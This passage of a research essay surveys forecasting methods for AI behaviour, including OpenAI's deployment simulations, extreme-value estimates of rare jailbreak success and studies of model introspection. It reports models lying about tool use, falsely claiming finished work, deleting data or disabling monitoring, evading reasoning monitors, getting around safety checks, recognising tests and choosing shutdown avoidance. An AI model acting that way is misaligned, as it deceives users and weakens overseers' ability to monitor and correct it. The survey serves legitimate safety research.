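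A related charge is that Centaur cheats. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can do well by continuing the sequence and ignoring the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat specialised models even when the text described no task at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order always to choose J. A person would have obeyed. Centaur went on predicting what the original participants had chosen, and still beat the specialised models in all four. (It did get worse, so it was not ignoring the text completely. And one could say that it did the right thing, because it was supposed to predict people who had never seen the order.)

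Liu and Ding tested only four experiments, and they had picked the ones where Centaur did best. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over chance by 16%. Replacing what participants saw, and the results of their choices, with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points" left the models below chance. The simple version of the criticism is therefore wrong for most experiments, although it holds for some where each choice depends heavily on the last. The below-chance result probably overstates slightly how much the models relied on the replaced details. A model that only lacked information could still score at chance, so a lower score suggests that the odd wording also disrupted its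 predictions.

Oh and Gobet's other finding, which matters more for forecasting, is that models with nearly equal scores on familiar experiments differed much more on new ones. On the familiar experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the eight models' scores were nearly nine times as spread out, and the larger models were clearly better. All fourteen models they fine-tuned did better on the familiar experiments than the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on the new ones.

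Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that these models explain nothing about how people choose. They propose using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much is left to explain. Binz and colleagues had already tried this on a study in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. An AI model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and let the best expert break ties. This rule predicted the choices less accurately than Centaur did, so the researchers looked for its mistakes among the choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly. In these, people had followed the best expert against the majority. A revised rule that combined the two considerations predicted as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

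### Surrogates for AI models

Fitting a surrogate to an AI model is in some ways easier than fitting one to a judge, because the forecaster can collect thousands of decisions in an afternoon and can repeat a question without the first answer affecting the second. The easiest surrogate to build is the average behaviour of other models, though one that takes account of the task is better.

The imaginary self-driving systems that failed more often on more winding roads or in thicker fog were predictable because someone had measured the roads and the fog. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as the amount of reasoning or specialist knowledge, and had a language model grade each question on every scale.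 They then used the grades to predict whether each of 15 models, including the one that did the grading, would answer correctly.

A version with a single scale shows the idea. Give each model an ability and each question a demand, and let

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

A model with an ability of 3.5 then has about an 82% chance of correctly answering a question with a demand of 2, and about an 18% chance with a demand of 5. With 18 scales, a question can be easy on one scale and hard on another, so two models with the same average score can have quite different chances of answering it correctly.

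Across 63 tasks, the demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than methods that worked from the raw text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. This is useful because a new legal question and an old chemistry question may require a similar amount of reasoning even if they look nothing alike. However, the method assumes that a model fails because the task is too hard, so it is little help in predicting when a model that could answer will instead refuse, flatter or lie. Task difficulty does not explain, for example, why the model trained on poisonous seafood recipes went wrong on the fishing trip.

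In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025), Dylan Sam, Marc Finzi and Zico Kolter predict whether a language model's answer is right from its replies to follow-up questions. After the model answers a question, the forecaster asks it a fixed set of further questions, such as whether it is confident in its answer, and records the probability of each reply. Twenty follow-up questions therefore produce 20 numbers for each answer. The forecaster collects these numbers for answers already known to be right or wrong, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. This is Hoffman's method applied to a language model instead of a clinician.

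The predictors can use replies that are dishonest or even nonsensical. If a model's replies express confidence 90% of the time when it is right and 97% of the time when it is wrong, the fitted weight is negative. The predictors did well on question-answering and reasoning tests, sometimes better than similar predictors that used the model's activations. They could also distinguish an ordinary model from one with hidden instructions to give wrong answers or put bugs in code.

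They work only after the model has answered, so they can forecast whether the answer is correct but not what it will be. They also depend on the link between replies and correctness staying the same. An update to the model could break that link, much as a new inflation target broke the economist's rule, and the forecaster would need newly marked answers to find out. A model that had learned to give reassuring replies whenever it was cheating would be a bigger problem, unless the forecaster had already caught some examples.

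### Scaling laws

Developers also want forecasts about models that do not exist yet. Scaling laws are formulas that they fit to small models in order to predict larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. L is the loss, the same −ln(p) score used for Centaur, averaged over next-token predictions in ordinary text. The 1.69 would remain at any scale, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would lower this by less than 0.02.

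Such formulas can predict loss very accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But customers buy models for their abilities, and particular abilities are harder to forecast, partly because many tasks require getting several steps right. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the task, and a forecaster who tracks only task completion has almost nothing to extrapolate from until the jump has begun.

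Some performance trends reverse as models grow. In the hindsight neglect test, models must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. The line fitted to the earlier models' scores did not predict this, because it contained no information about why those models had failed.

A scaling law assumes that the larger model is made the same way as the smaller ones, but by 2026 developers do much that this formula leaves out. After a language model's first stage of training, they train it further to turn it into an assistant (post-training), and they let it reason at length before answering. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that, before post-training, each new generation of models was better at predicting people's choices in psychology experiments. Post-training made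 the models worse at this, and the loss was larger in newer generations. A forecaster who extended the first trend to the assistants people use would have overestimated how well they predict those choices.

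## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

Developers can use scaling laws to make forecasts about a model before it is trained. Shortly before release, when they can run the model, the most useful forecast is often a rate, such as how many replies in every 100,000 will contain a lie about what the model did. Tests built to provoke misbehaviour are a poor guide to this rate because testers deliberately pick difficult prompts. A model that fails 20% of the hardest requests might fail one ordinary request in a thousand, or one in a million.

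### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct way to estimate the rate, which is to take real conversations with the current model and replay them with the new one. Williams and colleagues break this "deployment simulation" into steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
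2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Audit the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count the replies that it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

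If a grader flags 30 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. Freezing the graders stops anyone from redefining the misbehaviour after seeing the results. It also means the forecast is for how often the grader will flag a reply. If the grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the measured rate will be too low by the same proportion, so the forecast will still look accurate.

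The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. The real test was GPT-5.4, for which they publicly registered forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

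OpenAI published one forecast at the time, in the system card for GPT-5.4 (the safety document that accompanies a release). It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The study later measured 63.4, about 1.4 times as many.

### Right about the direction, less reliable about the size

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The comparison covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases, for a total of 27 changes in rate. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did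 so in 7.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were for extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Still, it seems fair to count these cases, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models. Over all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

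A forecast can be right about the direction of a change but far off on its size. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6.

Over all the categories and releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which fits with the correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates. A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the quality varied (rates per 100,000 replies):

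| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are excellent. Lying about tools more than tripled, and someone who assumed the old rate would continue would have missed the increase. In the other two rows, the old rate was the better forecast.

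This is why the simulation did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Common behaviours affect the researchers' score most. The simulation's gain on lying about tools was almost exactly cancelled by its loss on made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation clearly picked up something real about the new model, but a developer looking at the forecasts before release could not have known that the first two rows were right and the last two wrong.

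The researchers also corrected two mistakes that had favored their own method. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The other error had weakened the difficult prompts. After they fixed it, the simulation beat the difficult prompts' estimates of GPT-5.4's rates in six of nine categories, down from eight. The overall difference was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.047), and they do not count it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

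### The twenty-one-fold miss

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something, first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have learned of it in time by using this method. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about.

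For GPT-5.4, the simulation would have misled OpenAI. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but the rate roughly tripled. Assuming no change from the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three instead of 21.

A simulation can mispredict a new model's behaviour because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated conditions differ from real ones. To separate these causes, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, collected after release. Any remaining gap between simulated and real behaviour, apart from chance, had to come from the conditions. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's, which isolated the effect of the change in conversations.

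The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. If the conditions make a forecast three times too low and the old conversations make it 1.5 times too high, the forecast ends up two times too low.

Unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

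If they are right, this is good news, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but cannot collect next month's conversations in advance. However, each model in the study came out within months of the last, and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do, since users would start asking for new things.

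A model also may not have a single rate of misbehavior to forecast. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions while people are using it, which may cause some of this variation. Basing the forecast on only the most recent conversations would probably help.

### Whether the model can tell

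A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, but this is less of a problem here because the simulation resembles ordinary use. Williams and colleagues checked this on GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a given record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor its work.

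| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

The copies seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Their mistakes were reasonable, because many of the real conversations they called tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or doing school assignments.

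The rates are slightly lower in simulation than in real use, which is odd. One explanation, from a reply to Williams and colleagues' online post of the paper, is that models tend to suspect a test when something unexpected happens, such as a tool returning an error, and this may happen less in a simulation.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the study did not report whether a model is more suspicious in that case. The second and third measures also count only suspicions that the model writes down. But the gap between the simulation and the ordinary tests is so large that correcting for either limitation would probably not eliminate it.

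### When the model can act

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network. The files have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside the company. They gave the second model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. Then they showed an AI judge one real continuation and one simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about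 the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI now regularly publishes forecasts from such simulations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding work. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. When OpenAI's staff used the model, the monitors recorded an increase similar in size to the forecast. This forecast was harder to get right than most of the successful ones in the study, because it concerned agents and the rate was changing.

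OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then forecast a fall in serious misbehaviour. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for it than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the monitor that raises these flags reads the model's reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. Some of the fall might therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

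Probably not all of it does, because Astra also did better in behavioral tests. In one test, a safety check blocked a command from the model. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that the forecast is mainly about its own internal use, since outside customers give agents different work.

The main advantage of these forecasts is that anyone with the data can check them, but so far OpenAI has not always been able to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases, but rightly published forecasts anyway. By July, the company had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with what had happened.

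Forecasts of how often a model will misbehave may depend heavily on the method of measurement. In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, using a new method, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of harmful content on average. An outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from the new method rather than the model.

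### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared these conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of them with newer OpenAI models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with those in real use.

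Forecasts from WildChat were more accurate than one might expect, given that its conversations were two or three years old and two thirds of them had at most two messages from the user. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat conversations also elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use.

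Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll needed a range of about a factor of 11 in either direction to cover 95% of the forecasts. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have completed work, as for the rest. In 2023, few people were asking chatbots to do several hours of work on their own.

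Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts for the category of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

A forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 may still be more useful to an auditor than to OpenAI. OpenAI can assume that last month's rates will continue, and the simulation struggled to beat that assumption. An auditor can make the same assumption only if OpenAI publishes its rates.

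Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 deciding whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that puts models through invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Everyday conversations may reveal how a model would behave when a lot is at stake. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement says little about rare and serious behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which is true. (They also worried that an OpenAI model might favour its own company's models as a judge. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.)

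### Behaviour too rare to appear in the test

OpenAI says that its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and finding no cases would only put an upper limit on the rate. Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures before anyone has seen one.

A model may refuse two requests a hundred times out of a hundred each, yet one may have an elicitation probability of 10^-4 and the other 10^-6. The method can tell them apart because a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without seeing the model write it. If the sentence has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.01, the chance of the whole sentence is their product, 10^-6.

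The researchers use the most dangerous queries in the test to estimate how much more dangerous the worst one would be in a larger sample. Hydrologists similarly estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records, by assuming that extreme floods follow a regular pattern and extending that pattern to rarer floods.

To find a regular pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

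score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A probability of 10^-6 gives a score of −2.63, 10^-4 gives −2.22, and 0.5 gives 0.37. The score always rises with p, and no score, however high, corresponds to a probability above 1.

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

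Here a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores. Let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints this last line with "log n − b", which appears to be a sign error. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, read off Q for a larger n, and convert it back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

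Suppose that the highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a third less. Because Q rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in n, −log p keeps shrinking by a third:

| Queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
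| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

So a test in which no query had more than a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding leads to a forecast that, among 100,000 queries, the best will succeed about once in 60 attempts. (Here a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5. With the formula as printed, the forecast would be 99.6%.)

Part of the reason to expect a straight line is a theorem about the largest values in big random samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values tend to follow one of three patterns, one of which produces a straight line. The argument for expecting that pattern here is only an analogy. Jones and colleagues compare searching through more queries to training a model for longer, which scaling laws suggest improves the model's loss along a similar curve. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on how well it works.

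### How well the extrapolation works

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, designed to draw out dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers tested between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models, each before and after post-training.

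The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must have raised the average. Many of the misses concerned probabilities too small to matter in practice, since the average error was less than two percentage points. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than just the highest ones, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

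Underestimating how often a model will misbehave is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer can be led to think an unsafe model is safe. The straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time, and the bell-curve method 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate.

The probability of one exact sentence is easy to measure, but someone seeking dangerous information would accept any wording. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole replies and searching them for the key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would elicit this information in more than half of its replies.

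The researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices that no attacker had prompted. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged the model's answers over several questions. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to gain power.

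In the main experiment, the researchers also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces the dangerous answer. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

These forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. This was true in the experiments, where the same model wrote all the queries and the researchers split them at random. It would not hold for attackers who learn from their failures or users who find a new purpose for the model. If none of the test queries for the model trained on poisonous recipes had mentioned the sea, the ten highest scores might have formed a perfectly straight line that gave no information about fishing trips. The method fails on the million-code lock because every wrong code has the same zero chance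 of opening it, so there is no slope to extend.

The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

### A probability needs a source of prompts

Every figure for how often a model misbehaves depends on where the prompts came from. OpenAI's simulation used prompts from the company's users, while Jones and colleagues used prompts from a model that was trying to extract dangerous information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates a different quantity, which is how often a model's random sampling will produce a harmful reply to a single fixed prompt.

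Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) address this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by creating a source of prompts that anyone can reproduce. Their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 positions in a small helper model's token embedding space. It then replaces each position with the nearest token. Users would probably never type the resulting text, but it has an exact probability, and the method doesn't require access to the internals of the model under test.

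The behaviours that they study are expensive rather than wicked. One is writing an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, and the other is repeating the same phrases over and over. To measure how rare these are, the method works in stages:

1. Try 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest answers.
2. Make small changes to the random numbers behind those 100, accepting only changes that keep the answer at least as long as the shortest of them, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
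3. Keep the top 100 of these, and repeat until enough answers reach the target length.
4. Multiply the shares together.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. Each stage kept a tenth of the prompts, and in the last set 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. If all of them had been random, only one or two would have produced answers that long. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%.

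Eshra and colleagues compared the method with plain random sampling in four cases, and its average estimates agreed with the sampling results. They do not claim the method is accurate for much rarer events, where plain sampling would need too many samples to serve as a check.

The estimates depend heavily on the helper model. One Nvidia model wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts when its own tokens supplied the space of prompts, but to only 0.9% when a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family supplied it. Both figures are correct, but they describe how the model responds to two different collections of strange text. Eshra and colleagues say that neither figure estimates how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

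Keeping the helper fixed lets researchers compare models on the same prompts. With the Qwen helper, the chance of an overlong answer ranged from 0.13% for another Nvidia model to 100% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But even a comparison can depend on the choice of helper. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with the same two helpers. Nemotron was more prone to repetition with both, but by a factor of 1.2 with one and 7 with the other.

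## Asking the decision-maker what it would do

Asking the model what it would do would take much less computation than replaying a hundred thousand conversations. People ask one another this all the time, but they are not always good sources on themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people confidently give reasons for their choices that were not the causes.

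In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

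Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging which causes are plausible. Their answers are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The best evidence for this is that outsiders gave much the same answers, so participants could have reached theirs without introspection. In one study, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, either with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. But 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted that it would have.

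Nisbett and Wilson had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter turned out no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers accepted that people might explain a decision better if interrupted while making it.

Most of these studies asked people to explain a choice they had already made, whereas a forecaster wants to know about the next one. People can make the same kind of mistake when they predict their own choices. The more bystanders there are, the less likely each is to help a stranger in distress. When the psychologists Latané and Darley described their experiments on this effect to other people, those people predicted that the presence of bystanders would not affect their own behavior.

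### Self-prediction and privileged access

Self-prediction means forecasting one's own decisions. A driver who says she will stop at the next red light is probably right, but so is a passenger who says it about her. The driver's accuracy therefore doesn't show that she has any special knowledge of herself.

Privileged access is information a system has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. To show that a system has it, researchers must show that the system predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does. The outsider must have seen as much of that behaviour as the system has, and should be at least as good at forecasting in general. Otherwise the system might do better only because the outsider had less information or was a worse forecaster.

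Privileged access matters even to someone who only wants an accurate forecast. Without it, a model's answer describes what models like it tend to do and will miss whatever is peculiar to that model. For example, general knowledge of AI assistants would not have led anyone to ask the model trained on poisonous seafood recipes about a fishing trip.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported the first clear positive result for language models. A typical question asked the model for the second letter of what it would write if told to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct reply was "u". Asking for a letter kept the model from just completing the sentence, and it had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

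At first the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model with the same amount of training on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. When the roles were swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% as it was trained on more examples.

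In a second test, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to name the main character of a story they would write, or to say whether a film review they would write was positive. The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy, which developers worry about. After training, Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether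 a user's hint or follow-up question would sway it, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. The models did show privileged access to the second letter of a short answer, but anyone could find that out by running them.

### Twins, and clues in the question

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and an outsider more like Llama might have predicted it better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included outsiders nearly identical to the model being predicted. Several of its 21 open models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

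One experiment was about grammar. For a pair of sentences that differed in one feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", the researchers calculated how strongly the model preferred the first:

preference = log(probability of first sentence) − log(probability of second sentence)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it leaned towards one answer. A model with privileged access should give answers that track its own preferences more closely than its twin's, but the models' answers did not. The correlation between answers and preferences never exceeded 0.25 even within a single model, and the answers fitted a twin's preferences about as well. In general, the more alike two models were, the better one's answers tracked the other's preferences. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave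 the same result.

This shows that a model can look self-aware merely because the model it is compared with is too different from it. It doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder's models had also been poor at it before training. The test in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is harder to explain by such a difference, though there the researchers compared the model only with its former self.

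*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a model's answers about itself can also mislead when the question contains clues to the answer. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had divided sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. A simple classifier did as well as the model or better, using only the numbers that represent each sentence's words before the model processes them. The model's success was therefore weak evidence that it knew its own activations. In one version of the task, the groups had originally matched differences in the sentences' meaning. When that link was removed, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always guessing the larger group.

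Some experiments do exclude such clues. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capitals, directly to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues replied that the models might only be noticing that something was unusual. Four open models that they tested often reported an injection when the researchers had merely pushed them towards a concept through the prompt. (They could not run the same test on Lindsey's Claude models.)

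Singh and colleagues also require more of introspection than privileged access. They argue that the model must represent its own state *as* a state, so simulating an answer, as Binder's models may do, would not count. That may be right as an account of introspection, but a forecaster can ignore it, because a model that could reliably simulate its own next decision would be just as useful whether or not it represented itself as doing so. Noticing an injected concept is of little direct use to a forecaster, since it concerns the model's current state and doesn't show what the model will do later.

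### Nine behaviours, twelve entries, fifteen methods

Second letters and sentence probabilities are a long way from the questions that a developer would want to ask. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study from September, tested self-prediction on nine more relevant measures:

- answering exam questions correctly;
- giving up a correct answer when the user insists on another;
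- choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points;
- deciding differently about people from different demographic groups;
- using a forbidden tool under pressure;
- breaking an airline's rules when a customer keeps pushing;
- handing such a customer over to a human;
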